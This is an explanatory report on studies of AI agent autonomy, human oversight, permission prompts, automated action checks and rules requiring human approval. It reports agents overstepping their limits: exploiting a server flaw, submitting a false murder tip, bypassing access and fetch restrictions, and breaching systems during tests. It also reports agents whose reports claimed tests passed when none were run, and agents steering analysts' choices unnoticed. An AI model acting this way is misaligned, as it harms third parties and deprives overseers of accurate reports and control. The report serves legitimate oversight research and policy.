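An agent can be very independent when little is at stake. For example, one might check a system every few minutes without being asked, and a mistaken check usually does little harm. An agent that retrieves medical records scores low on autonomy because it acts at a user's request, but it could show private information to the wrong person.

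The risk score for cryptocurrency trading is surprisingly low, given that an agent trading on its own can lose its owner's money. Claude may have scored it low because of signs that the sums were small or the money was imaginary. Anthropic cannot determine whether anyone executed the trades.

The average could also hide some dangerous trades. If 85% of the calls in a cluster score 1 and 15% score 9, the average is 0.85 × 1 + 0.15 × 9 = 2.2. A cluster in which nearly every call scores 2 could have almost the same average without any call that Claude considered dangerous.

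In the table, the clusters with higher risk mostly have lower autonomy. Anthropic picked these clusters because they were extreme on one scale, and such clusters will usually be closer to average on the other. The pattern therefore doesn't show that companies supervise agents more closely when more is at stake.

Anthropic's chart of all the clusters is better evidence. In it, risk scores are mostly low, while autonomy varies widely. Agents that book restaurants or make small changes to code score 3 to 4 on autonomy, and those that sort customer service requests or enter data science competitions score above 6. Few clusters score high on both risk and autonomy, though Anthropic notes that this region of the chart is "not empty". Of the clusters in the table, only the one for API key theft scores above 5 on both.

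The region may look emptier than it is. It contains few kinds of action, but each point on the chart is a cluster that can include many calls. The privacy filter also hides rare uses, so if only two companies let agents control industrial machinery unsupervised, that work would probably not appear. Anthropic expects agents that score high on both scales to become more common as agents spread to fields where mistakes have more serious consequences. The growth in payment tools that Stein found is consistent with this.

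### What counts as a person being involved

Anthropic reports that 80% of tool calls came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or a requirement for human approval. In 73% of calls, a person appeared to be approving, directing or reviewing the agent's work.

The 73% covers different degrees of supervision, because Claude checked whether a person was involved "in some way". The online shop's developer, who approves every edit, would count. Her colleague, who types one request, turns off the permission prompts and goes to lunch, could also count, because he directed the agent. The share of actions that someone approved or watched may therefore be lower than 73%.

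A safeguard may also have little to do with the action in question. For example, a company might stop its agent from opening files outside one folder but let it email anyone.

Even under these generous definitions, about 270,000 of the sampled calls had no sign of a person and about 200,000 had no sign of a safeguard. Many calls probably belong to both groups, so adding the two numbers would count those calls twice.

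The true number of calls without a person is probably higher, because Claude sometimes saw a person where there was none and rarely made the opposite mistake. This is partly because a conversation can contain the words of people who aren't directing the agent, such as the comments an agent checks for abuse on a website. Claude could make the same mistake in tests where another AI plays the user, as in the experiments by Trinh and colleagues.

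If Claude was wrong in one in ten of the calls where it reported that a person was involved, the true share would be about 66% instead of 73%. If it was wrong in one in five, the share would be about 58%. Anthropic therefore treats its estimates as upper bounds on human involvement. In a footnote, it gives 80% as the upper bound on calls with direct human oversight, but some of those calls may have had only technical restrictions, so its own 73% is a tighter limit.

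These upper bounds cover only the human involvement that Claude could see. A company might have an employee read every letter its agent drafts before mailing it, and the API request might not mention that review. Anthropic acknowledges that it can't observe such later checks. The 73% probably overstates how many calls had a person involved at the time, but it could understate how many of the agents' results someone eventually reviewed.

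### Less involvement in complex tasks

Human involvement was less common on harder tasks. Claude found some form of it in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code. The figure was 67% for highly complex tasks, such as finding unknown security flaws or writing a compiler (a program that translates code into instructions a computer can run).

Anthropic suggests two reasons why people are less often involved in complex tasks. Approving each step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows, and complex tasks may come disproportionately from experienced users, who give Claude more independence in Claude Code. The second reason is harder to check on the API, where Anthropic can't directly measure how experienced users are. Some complex tasks, such as searching for security flaws, may also be more often part of automated tests that nobody supervises step by step.

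Some of the gap could also come from Claude's mistakes. Claude may wrongly report that a person is involved in simple tasks such as checking a comment for abuse. If 23% of its reports of a person's involvement were wrong on the simplest tasks and none were wrong on complex ones, the true share would be 67% for both. The errors would have to be very uneven to explain the whole gap, so at least part of the decline is probably real.

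Long tasks may create a different error. Forty steps into a job, the user's last message is far back in the conversation, so Claude may be less likely to judge that a person is involved, even though the user may still be waiting for the result.

### How many runs include an irreversible action?

Claude judged that only 0.8% of the actions were irreversible. Anthropic's example is sending an email to a customer. In a sample of nearly a million, 0.8% is about 8,000 actions, and an agent may take dozens of actions in one run. If each action had a 0.8% chance of being irreversible, independently of the others, the chance of at least one in a run of *n* actions would be

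1 − 0.992^*n*.

For a run of 100 actions, that is 55%. For a run of 46, about the average session in *AgentLogs*, it is 31%.

The actions in a run aren't independent, because they serve the same job. A customer service agent may finish nearly every run by sending an email. A coding agent may edit hundreds of files without doing anything irreversible, since programmers usually keep earlier versions.

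The share of actions that are irreversible doesn't determine the share of runs that include one. Suppose agents carry out 1,000 runs of 100 actions each, and 800 of the 100,000 actions are irreversible, all of them sent emails. If 800 runs each end with one email, 80% of runs include an irreversible action. If eight runs consist entirely of emails, only 0.8% do. Anthropic can't link API calls into runs, so it can't tell which case is closer to the truth, and the 55% is only an illustration.

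A share this small is also sensitive to labeling errors. If Claude wrongly labeled another 1% of all the calls as reversible, the true share would be 1.8%, more than double the reported figure. Much of the 0.8% could also be reversible actions that Claude wrongly labeled as irreversible. Claude would often have had to guess, because whether an action can be undone may depend on facts outside the conversation. For instance, a deleted file is recoverable if the company has a backup.

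Whether an action can be reversed doesn't determine whether it is harmful. Nobody can unsend a meeting reminder, but the cluster of reminders has an average risk of only 1.7. Retrieving a medical record may look reversible because it leaves the hospital's database unchanged, but if the wrong person reads the record, the hospital can't undo the disclosure.

The most worrying actions are both irreversible and unsupervised. In its main text, Anthropic reports the share of all calls in each category but not the share in both. If irreversible actions lacked a visible person as often as other actions did, about 2,200 of the 8,000 were unsupervised. The number would be much lower if companies usually require approval before an agent does something permanent. In principle, it could be all 8,000, since 270,000 calls showed no sign of a person.

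### Were the riskiest actions only tests?

Anthropic expects that many of the riskiest clusters were evaluations, including many of the apparent attempts to steal data. This is plausible because security researchers often ask models to attempt break-ins, and one of the clusters explicitly involves red-teaming. But the company can't confirm it, because the same tool call could move a container of sodium in a real laboratory or a simulated one, and a criminal has good reason to tell Claude that an attack is only a test.

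Tests also affect the reassuring figures, because practice problems for coding agents add many harmless, reversible actions to the sample. If Anthropic could remove every test, the share of risky actions could rise or fall.

Even when an action is part of a test, it can affect people outside the test. In October 2026 Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described four kinds of action that Claude had taken on real systems:

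- It exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server.
- It submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have.
- It worked around restrictions to reach data that required a fee or an access token, which is a digital pass.
- It used services that shorten web addresses to get around limits in its tool for fetching pages.

Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state and local government agencies. Anthropic notified each agency and briefed the White House. The company withheld the organizations' names, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. It judged that the cases had minimal real-world impact.

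Philadelphia's police said they had received one of the forms. A Claude model sent them a false tip about an unsolved murder on 18 July 2026, according to *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (Hutchinson, 2026). *Anthropic's Claude AI fabricates eyewitness account, submits false murder tip* (Sinkewicz, 2026) reports that this happened during automated testing of Claude Haiku 4.5. The model wrote that it recalled "seeing someone matching the description in the area" and left the name and contact fields blank, according to *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (IANS, 2026). Anthropic told the police on 7 October, 81 days after the tip, according to *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (CBS News, 2026).

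The February scoring method might not have rated this action as especially risky. Filling in a web form is an ordinary step for an agent that uses a browser. If Haiku treated the website as part of the exercise, another Claude model reading the same conversation could have done the same and scored the action low. A person who recognized the website as a real police page would probably have scored it much higher.

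Anthropic considers these cases significantly less severe than some it had disclosed earlier. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four occasions on which Claude models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems during security tests. The test instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had given Claude access to the open internet. One of the four incidents happened in January 2026, within the period the February study covers, though nothing suggests it was in the study's sample.

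These incidents also show how hard it is to identify harmful tests afterward. Anthropic found the first three by searching about 141,000 transcripts that it believed might have involved internet access. That search missed another set of transcripts with internet access, and Anthropic found the fourth incident only after coming across that set in August. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked most relevant, and found no further cases as severe. Anthropic had transcripts of the tests for these searches, but for its customers' tests in the February study it had only isolated tool calls that it couldn't inspect by hand.

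Tests run by outside organizations can also go wrong. The UK AI Security Institute asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The institute had deliberately left internet access on, and the model ran without the safeguards against cyberattacks that Anthropic applies to its general releases. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the intended scope of the test in ways that affected real people and organizations.

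The 21% rate doesn't apply to the February clusters, because Mythos 5 is a later model and a hacking test with safeguards off is far more dangerous than most API use. Many tests run in isolated environments where an agent can't reach anyone. To estimate how much harm the riskiest clusters could have done, Anthropic would need to know which tests had access to real systems.

After its review, Anthropic cut off live web access for its internal evaluations, according to Southern's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (2026). Сизов's *Anthropic не може надійно контролювати своїх агентів на базі штучного інтелекту* (2026), an article on a Ukrainian technology site, reports that the restriction will last until the company is confident that it can control its agents. Сизов adds that Anthropic considers its alignment training, which is meant to make Claude behave as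 intended, not yet sufficient for web search and computer use. Customers' agents use both on live websites.

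## Do people catch an agent's mistakes?

In the one large experiment on whether people catch an agent's dangerous actions, paid testers approved 86% of the dangerous commands in their permission prompts, while an automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. In other studies, analysts mostly adopted their agent's preferences without mentioning it, and people who reviewed an agent's work overlooked small errors that spoiled the result. Anthropic's February study didn't measure how often people stopped a mistake, only how often they approved actions or interrupted Claude.

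### What a 97% approval rate means

Anthropic reported in August 2026 that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval. The company thinks this difference suggests that many people approve permission prompts by reflex.

The approval rate can't show that by itself. If 97% of commands are fine, a developer who reads every one carefully will approve 97%. The online shop's developer had good reason to approve all four prompts because they were harmless.

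Plans also give people more to object to. Suppose users object to 3% of steps, the same rate at which they reject prompts, and reject a plan if they object to any step in it. They would then reject about 39% of 16-step plans (1 − 0.97^16). The plan length is hypothetical, but the example shows that people could reject far more plans than prompts even if they read both equally closely. Many users also ask for a plan because they want to change it before work starts.

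People's settings are better evidence that they find the prompts a burden. In June 2026, about half of the active users of Claude Code's terminal version had written a rule that let certain commands run without a prompt. Many of these rules covered every command, or every program in a language such as Python, which is almost as broad because a Python program can delete files or send data anywhere. A quarter of interactive sessions started with all permission checks bypassed. The 97% covers only the prompts that people still saw, so it leaves out many of the people with the least patience for them.

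### One dangerous command among the routine ones

To test people's attention directly, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor. The testers worked on code in an environment built for the study. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behavior.

Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only the text changed, so approving it did no damage. Anthropic compared the testers' answers with auto mode's decisions on the same commands. Auto mode is the Claude Code setting in which a second model reviews actions in place of the user.

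| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers blocked 13.6% of the commands and auto mode blocked 89%. Having both review every command would have helped little more than auto mode alone, because together they blocked 943 commands, only six more than auto mode did. The testers caught 5% of the commands that auto mode missed, compared with 15% of those it blocked, so some commands were probably hard for both to recognize as dangerous.

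Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed flat. Fatigue is the obvious explanation for the drop, but Anthropic doesn't say whether the researchers randomized when the dangerous command appeared. If they didn't, the testers who had already answered 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest from the start.

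The experiment probably differs from ordinary work. The testers had none of their own code at stake, while a developer who could lose a week's work has more reason to read what she approves. The testers also didn't know the project well, which would make an out-of-place command harder to spot. Some may have assumed, correctly, that nothing in a test environment could do harm. But people who know they are being evaluated may take more care than usual, and mistakes in real projects are often less obvious than a clearly dangerous command.

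The results also don't show how often auto mode blocks harmless commands, which matters because a check that blocked everything would have caught all 1,053. The nearest figure Anthropic gives comes from one customer, the payroll company Gusto, where about 10% of sessions included at least one block, though some of those blocks were presumably justified.

Anthropic had a commercial interest in the result because it was testing its own product. It reports that auto mode users at its business customers submit about 25% more finished code changes. Even so, developers working on their own projects could match auto mode only if they caught dangerous commands more than six times as often as the testers did.

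### Harm in real sessions

Anthropic also looked for harm in real use by examining Claude Code sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had flagged for review. It included only sessions from accounts that had agreed to let the company use their data. A model then scored each session from 0 to 10 for the severity of any harm and for how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Overwriting a scratch file would score 0 for severity, deleting rows from a live database 7, and leaking a company's entire source code 10.

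Among flagged sessions in which people approved actions by hand, 6.3% contained harm of level 7 or above that the user hadn't explicitly requested. In auto mode, the figure was 2.4%. The gap held at every severity level Anthropic tested.

But these are percentages of flagged sessions, so they depend on what the safety system flags. Suppose people run 100,000 sessions in each mode, and 24 in each mode contain serious unintended harm. If the system flags 381 manual sessions and 1,000 auto mode sessions, including all the harmful ones, the harmful shares are 6.3% and 2.4%, even though auto mode is no safer. This could happen if, for example, blocked commands made the system more likely to flag a session. If the system instead flagged more manual sessions for trivial reasons, the comparison would understate auto mode's advantage. Anthropic could settle this by reporting serious harm as a share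 of all sessions.

Auto mode was also optional at the time, so people chose which group they were in. Those who turned it on may have been more experienced or worked on lower-risk projects. The testers' experiment avoids this problem because each command went to both a person and auto mode. Still, the real sessions add evidence that manual approval lets serious harm through outside a laboratory.

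### Fewer prompts by default

Auto mode became the default for new Claude Code sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans on 14 August 2026. People who had already chosen another default kept it, and large companies and API customers still had to turn auto mode on. On 22 October, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default the following week in most of its other Claude apps on the same plans.

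The check is designed to stop actions that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's working environment. When it blocks something, Claude usually looks for a safer method or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in one session, Claude Code goes back to manual approval. In one case at Anthropic, Claude failed to upload a report to an internal drive, then tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. The check blocked that and prompted the user for a decision.

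Anthropic commissioned an evaluation from an outside company, Trajectory Labs, in which none of 720 attempts to hijack Claude with malicious instructions succeeded when auto mode was on. This is weak evidence that auto mode's check works, because only 0.09% of attempts succeeded against Anthropic's latest models without it. Outside researchers have got past the check in other tests, and Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

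With auto mode on, a user may see only a few requests a day, most of them for actions that the check has already blocked. People might read these more carefully than they read frequent, routine prompts. But the testers caught only about 17% of dangerous commands even early in a session, so showing fewer prompts may not be enough. Requests would probably also have to include the reason the check blocked the action.

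### Who decides what to do?

People who no longer approve each step still choose the goal and judge the result. In its June 2026 report on Claude Code, Anthropic credited users with about 70% of planning decisions and 20% of execution decisions. Planning decisions are about what to do, which approach to take and what counts as finished. Execution decisions include which files to change, what code to write and which commands to run.

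In the shop's case, whether to take the discount off before tax is a planning decision. Claude asked and the developer answered, so she made the decision. But suppose Claude had recommended taking it off after tax, in line with a note in the code, and she had typed "OK". In one sense she decided, because she could have refused. But she might just as easily have accepted the opposite recommendation, so Claude may have effectively made the decision. The report's main text doesn't explain whether a recommendation the user accepts counts as Claude's decision or the user's.

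Planning and execution are also harder to separate than the two percentages suggest. For *Atlas* (2026), researchers interviewed 12 scientists and engineers who used coding agents almost daily, some for runs of more than 19 hours. They said their written plans didn't fully specify the choices agents made, and they had to work out afterwards how those choices related to their research goals. An agent can therefore make decisions that affect the result when it is only supposed to be carrying out a plan.

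### Fifty analysts and a coin flip

*Who's Aligned to Whom?*, by Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin (Anthropic, October 2026), reports a randomized trial that measured how far an agent's preferences determine such choices. Fifty people who analyze cause and effect in data used Claude Code to evaluate an advisory program run by a fictional farming cooperative. They then recommended either extending the program to all farms or ending it.

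Each analyst faced four choices along the way, and both options were defensible every time. Turner (2026), in *AI advice and expert judgment*, lists them:

- measure crop yield per hectare or per dollar of operating cost
- compare farms' productivity after adjusting for their differences, or compare how much it changed over time
- assess the program for all member farms or only for those enrolled
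- count every farm equally or give more weight to farms that produce more

For each analyst, separate coin flips determined which option the agent would favor in each choice and in the final recommendation. Hidden instructions told the agent which side to argue for, according to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), an article on a German AI news site. They also told it to be honest, not to falsify data, and to change its position if the data clearly contradicted it. No participant suspected that the agent's preferences had been assigned.

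The coin flip makes the result easy to interpret. An analyst who ignored the agent would match its assigned preference half the time, whatever her own views were. The participants matched it on 86% of the four analytical choices. Suppose the agent's preference settles a fraction *f* of choices, and the rest match it only by chance. Then

*f* + (1 − *f*)/2 = 0.86,

which gives *f* = 0.72. On this simple model, the coin flip settled 72% of the choices.

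Many participants probably had no opinion for the agent to change. KIberblick reports that in 77% of decisions, the agent stated its preference before the participant had taken a side. In 39%, the participant neither took a side nor asked about alternatives. Even participants who had already taken a side switched 60% of the time when the agent disagreed.

The agent's view on the final recommendation had a smaller effect, raising the chance of a matching recommendation by an estimated 17 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. Yet the agent's assigned preferences on the four earlier choices correctly predicted 82% of the recommendations, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common one. The researchers had not planned this second analysis, so it needs repeating. It suggests that an agent can influence a conclusion through the steps that lead up to it, even when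 its direct advice has little effect.

Participants remembered most of their decisions accurately, and more than half considered the recommendation more their own than the agent's. When Herdagdelen and colleagues asked them to justify their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word. Only 15% mentioned the agent, so a manager reading these explanations would have had little idea of its role.

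### What the trial implies for the 70%

Claude may have made some of the planning decisions that Anthropic credits to users. If one in three of those decisions resembled the choices in the trial, and Claude's preference determined 72% of that third, the share of planning decisions that users made themselves would fall from 70% to about 53%.

The one-in-three figure is invented, and the 72% figure is probably too high for ordinary work. The researchers chose close calls and told the agent to argue for one side. The analysts knew the methods but were new to the subject, and nearly a third had at most two years of experience in analysis. By contrast, a developer who asks Claude to fix her shop's checkout knows the shop and has already made the main planning decision. The trial was also small and used a single task with artificial data. The researchers registered their analysis plan only after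 the first 17 participants had begun.

But ordinary agents also favor some options over others. When the researchers ran the agent without assigning it a side, it chose the same five options in 91% of runs, KIberblick reports. An agent with no instructions to persuade may argue less forcefully, but if many analysts use the same model, it could steer them all in the same direction, and their agreement would then look like independent confirmation. Anthropic's summary of the trial, *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026), describes it as a test of the assumption that experts who delegate work to an agent still make the decisions that matter.

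Following the agent was not a mistake in this trial, since both options were reasonable. The agent may also have improved the work. 凤凰网's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), an article on a Chinese news site, reports serious flaws in method or code in 55% of analyses done without AI and 6% of those done with it. The median time was 90 minutes without AI and 65 with it. The coin flips decided which option the agent preferred, but not who used it, so differences between the two groups of analysts may explain part of these gaps. Still, an analyst could reasonably rely on an agent when the work done with it has so few serious flaws, and so stop noticing which choices it has made for her.

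The researchers suggest having agents give the best argument for each option, or ask for the user's view before offering their own. Turner, a data scientist, thinks users could get much of this with standing instructions that tell the agent to point out such choices and explain why a competent analyst might decide differently. The trial compared only agents that argued for one side, so it doesn't show how well either remedy works.

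### What agents' own reports leave out

After a long turn, a developer often starts by reading the agent's final message, which describes what the agent did. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) compared such messages with automatic logs of the agents' actions. The paper used an earlier release of the public collection in which Stanford researchers had counted questions and interruptions. That release contained 5,851 sessions, 83% of them from Claude Code.

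A model split each report into separate claims, and the researchers matched every claim to at most one action in the log. On average, a report referred to 9.4% of the actions. In a second test, a model read only the report and tried to infer how many actions of each kind the agent had taken, such as reading files, editing them or running commands. Its counts scored 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 is a perfect match with the log.

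The one-in-eleven figure mostly reflects how short the reports are. A typical session had 59 actions, and a typical report made four claims. If each claim matches one action, even a good report can cover at most 7% of the actions. A claim such as "updated all twelve price files" would count as covering only one edit. Readers don't want a report that lists every file the agent opened, so a low percentage isn't necessarily a fault.

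False claims would be a more serious problem. One report in the collection read "All tests pass," but the agent had searched through the test files and never run a test. According to another, the agent had created a pull request (a set of code changes submitted for review), but the log contained no command to create one. The researchers checked 99 claims by hand and found supporting actions for only 36.

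These 99 claims were harder to verify than most because they came from those that simple matching rules couldn't place, so the result doesn't mean that nearly two-thirds of all claims are false. The researchers also wanted to use a model to estimate how many claims lacked support across the whole collection. The model found support for 66 of the 99 and agreed with the human reader only 56% of the time, so they drew no conclusion from its results.

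A developer can't easily tell from how short a report is that something went wrong. In sessions where the developer later changed or removed some of the agent's code, the share of actions left out of the report was only about 1.6 percentage points higher than in other sessions. Looking for a test run in the log, or running the tests again, is a better way to check a claim that the tests pass.

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also found that the further an agent departed from its plan, the more its report resembled the plan rather than what it had done. This would worry anyone who approves a plan and later reads only the report. But part of the finding follows from how they measured it. They scored how much of the report's sequence of actions also appeared, in order, in the plan and in the log of what the agent did, then subtracted the log score from the plan score. If the agent carried out every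 planned step in order, any sequence the report shares with the plan is also in the log, so the plan score can't be higher. It can be higher only if the agent departed from the plan. Some increase was therefore built into the measure, and the study doesn't show how much of the effect would remain without it.

### Displays that make errors easier to find

A fuller record of an agent's steps isn't necessarily enough for people to catch its mistakes. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, each with 12 people, of an agent that can use a web browser. In the first study, participants could watch the agent work, read a description of every action, look at screenshots and take over at any point.

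Participants used the agent for three everyday tasks at once. Excluding attempts that ran out of time or hit technical errors, the person and the agent together got the wrong result in one of nine attempts to order a pizza, five of ten to list recipes for tuna appetizers, and ten of twelve to work out the savings from annual aquarium passes. In the failed pizza order, the participant had added garlic puffs and fries. The written record listed all three items as added to the cart, and the participant believed it, although the browser showed only two.

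Participants found the record long and repetitive, especially when they returned to it after doing something else. In the second study, the researchers tried three kinds of summary on tasks the agent had already finished. People found the most errors with a summary that set out what the task required, and the fewest with a flowchart of the agent's process. Those who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent had followed a "reasonable" process. An overview of the steps can hide a mistake in one of them and make the work look sound.

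The final study tested a new interface that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. For the shop, such a display might show that Claude had assumed the discount comes off before tax, so the developer wouldn't have to discover this in the code. Participants found errors about 0.65 standard deviations faster with the new design. Their accuracy improved by only 0.18 standard deviations, which the researchers considered no meaningful effect, although a moderate effect could easily go undetected in a study of 12 people. Among participants who missed an error, confidence that the agent was right was 0.85 standard deviations higher with the new display than with the old one.

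## Should rules require a person to approve each action?

The evidence gives little support for requiring a person to approve everything an agent does. But it also doesn't show that the alternative Anthropic recommends to lawmakers, watching an agent and stepping in, is safe enough. A rule requiring approval only for actions that could do serious or permanent harm is easier to defend.

### Anthropic's recommendations

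In the February study, Anthropic recommended that companies monitor agents after release. It also encouraged developers to train models to recognize when they are unsure and raise the problem with a person. It said companies that build products on these models should give users a trustworthy view of what an agent is doing and a simple way to redirect it. Its examples from Claude Code are real-time steering, which lets users correct Claude as it works, and OpenTelemetry, an open standard for recording what software does.

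Anthropic avoided strong recommendations on most points because research on agents in real use had only just begun. It was more confident that lawmakers should not require particular forms of oversight, such as human approval of every action.

Its argument runs roughly as follows:

1. As people gain experience with Claude Code, they approve fewer individual actions and interrupt more often.
2. This suggests that they are still overseeing Claude, by watching it and stepping in when needed.
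3. Oversight is effective when people are in a position to step in at the moments that matter, whether or not they approve each action.
4. A rule requiring approval of every action would therefore add friction without necessarily making anyone safer.
5. Lawmakers should focus instead on whether people can effectively monitor agents and intervene.

The first two steps describe what users choose to do, while the fourth is about what is safe. Suppose experienced factory workers removed the guards from their machines more often than beginners did. Some might be skilled enough to work safely without guards, but we would have to compare injuries to find out. Anthropic made no such comparison for agents in its February study.

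Users also don't bear all of the harm. If the online shop's developer doesn't review Claude's changes to the checkout, and the checkout then overcharges customers, they lose money. Safety rules exist largely to protect people like those customers, and the developer may accept risks they would refuse, so her preferences are a poor guide to what the rules should allow.

Anthropic acknowledges in a footnote that software is unusually easy to supervise. In fields where checking an agent's work takes as much expertise as doing it, the company expects the move away from approvals to be slower or to look different. A general rule requiring approval of each action would cover those fields too.

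In the August experiment, testers approved most of the dangerous commands they saw, which supports the fourth step better than the February data do. But the experiment compared human approval with an automated check. Neither study tested whether people catch more problems by watching an agent than by approving each of its actions, so the fifth step lacks direct evidence.

Anthropic also has a commercial interest in fewer interruptions. In *Trustworthy agents in practice*, it wrote that an agent stopping at every possible question gives up most of the autonomy that makes it useful. A flexible rule would also leave more of the design to companies like Anthropic. These interests are a reason to look for support from people less enthusiastic about agents, though they don't make Anthropic's argument wrong.

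### Critics of both prompts and watching

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) provide some of that support in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*. They agree that repeated prompts tire people out, and add that a user has to judge the safety of every step while pursuing her own goal.

But they also expect passive watching to fail. Someone who monitors a system that rarely goes wrong loses track of what it is doing and gets out of practice at the work, so she is least prepared when the system does fail. Lisanne Bainbridge described this in 1983 as an irony of automation. Much of the evidence in the 2026 paper comes from older kinds of automation, from chatbots and from developers' own accounts, so it's unclear how strong the effect is for people who supervise agents.

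Mitchell and colleagues propose making oversight more demanding at important moments and less tedious the rest of the time. For example, an agent could present all the changes from a logical unit of work together, but wait for an explicit check before a consequential step. Reviewers could record their own view before seeing the agent's recommendation. Employers could schedule breaks and have people regularly do the work without AI.

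They also suggest planting known errors in an agent's work to see whether the reviewer notices. This would let regulators measure whether people can "effectively monitor and intervene", the standard Anthropic prefers. Zhu and Cai (2026), in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, warn against treating a takeover button as proof of control. They would let agents do more only where evidence shows that failures get noticed and that people can recover from them safely. A regulator could ask a company to show that its staff catch a certain share of planted errors, though someone would have to decide what share is high enough.

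Such tests have drawbacks. Mitchell and colleagues note that measuring how closely people review an agent's work is a form of workplace surveillance, and that employers could use the results to judge staff performance. Reviewers might also learn to spot the planted errors without getting better at finding real ones.

### Limits on autonomy itself

Lawmakers could also limit agents' independence. Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, argue that risk grows as people hand over more control. They considered how greater autonomy affects 14 values, including privacy, safety and accuracy. Some benefits grew along with the risks, because a more independent agent can help with more tasks. But they found no clear benefit in full autonomy, which they define as the ability to write and run code beyond limits set in advance.

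They give the example of a false alarm in 1980, when computers showed more than 2,000 Soviet missiles heading for North America. People discovered the mistake by checking other warning systems.

The 2025 paper calls for reliable overrides and clear limits on what agents can do, but not for approval of every action, so its position is compatible with Anthropic's advice. Claude Code writes and runs code, and whether it counts as fully autonomous depends on the limits around it. A developer who switches off every permission check on a computer connected to live systems comes much closer to what the paper opposes than one who limits it to a sandbox. The paper reasons about possible harms but doesn't measure them, so it doesn't show how much riskier the first setup is.

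In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) treat an agent's autonomy as a design choice that developers can make separately from its capability. They describe five roles for the user, ordered from least to most autonomy for the agent. The last column applies them to the shop.

| User's role | How the work is divided | Fixing the checkout |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | The user plans and directs, and the agent helps on request | The developer finds the faulty line and asks Claude to suggest a correction |
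| Collaborator | Both plan and do the work, and the user can take over | Claude edits the code while the developer rewrites the test |
| Consultant | The agent leads but seeks the user's views | Claude asks whether the discount comes off before tax |
| Approver | The agent turns to the user only when stuck or before consequential actions | Claude settles the tax order itself and asks before updating the live site |
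| Observer | The user can watch or shut the agent down | Claude fixes and updates the site, and the developer can only stop it |

An "approver" in this sense has an agent that decides most things alone. A developer who approves every edit is not an approver, because an agent that must consult its user before each action has low autonomy. Experienced Claude Code users who turn off approval prompts aren't observers, because they can still redirect Claude.

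Feng and colleagues propose that an outside body, such as the UK AI Security Institute or METR, certify the highest level of autonomy at which an agent will operate. Lawmakers could then, for instance, ban observer-level agents from hiring decisions without specifying when a person must approve an action. Each certificate would cover a particular model, set of tools and setting, and would have to be renewed if any of them changed. Claude Code would be hard to certify at a low level because its users can switch off the approval prompts.

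The proposed test may also fail to distinguish an agent designed to consult people from one that is just bad at the task. Evaluators would first run the agent alone, then add human help until it succeeded often enough, and either kind of agent could need a lot of help.

### Approval for the actions that matter most

After a meeting in Singapore in May 2026, more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, including staff of AI companies and government institutes, reached a consensus on a middle position. They concluded that people can't approve every action as agents take on longer jobs, and recommended setting points at which a person has to decide, based on how risky, sensitive and reversible the action is. Between those points, people could watch the agent, review its work in batches or have another AI help check it. Developers could relax the approval requirements for agents that had proved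 reliable.

This isn't fully independent support for Anthropic's view, because the section on oversight cites the February study and one of the study's authors, Gabriel Nicholas, is among the contributors.

If a rule required approval only for the 0.8% of API calls that Claude judged irreversible in the February data, a person would see roughly eight prompts per 1,000 calls instead of 1,000. In the August experiment, testers did worst after 50 or more prompts. At 0.8%, an agent would make about 6,250 calls before its user had seen 50 prompts.

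The real number would be higher, because the rule would also cover some reversible actions that could do serious harm. The agent or its software would have to recognize all of these actions in advance. A simple rule might have missed the false murder tip, because Claude sent it through an ordinary web form.

### What EU law requires

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of AI systems that it classes as high-risk. These include systems used in hiring, education and law enforcement, and safety components of products such as medical devices. The requirement would probably cover an agent that screens job applicants but not one that fixes a shop's checkout.

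The European Commission's *Article 14* gives the current text. Providers have to design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use, with measures that suit its risks, its level of autonomy and its setting. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people responsible for oversight must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for problems
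- stay aware that they may rely on it too much
- interpret its output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene, or stop it safely

The article requires people to confirm individual results only when a system identifies someone remotely from biometric data, such as images of their face. At least two qualified people must then confirm the match separately before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for uses such as policing and border control. For other high-risk systems, the article leaves the form of oversight open, which is close to what Anthropic recommends.

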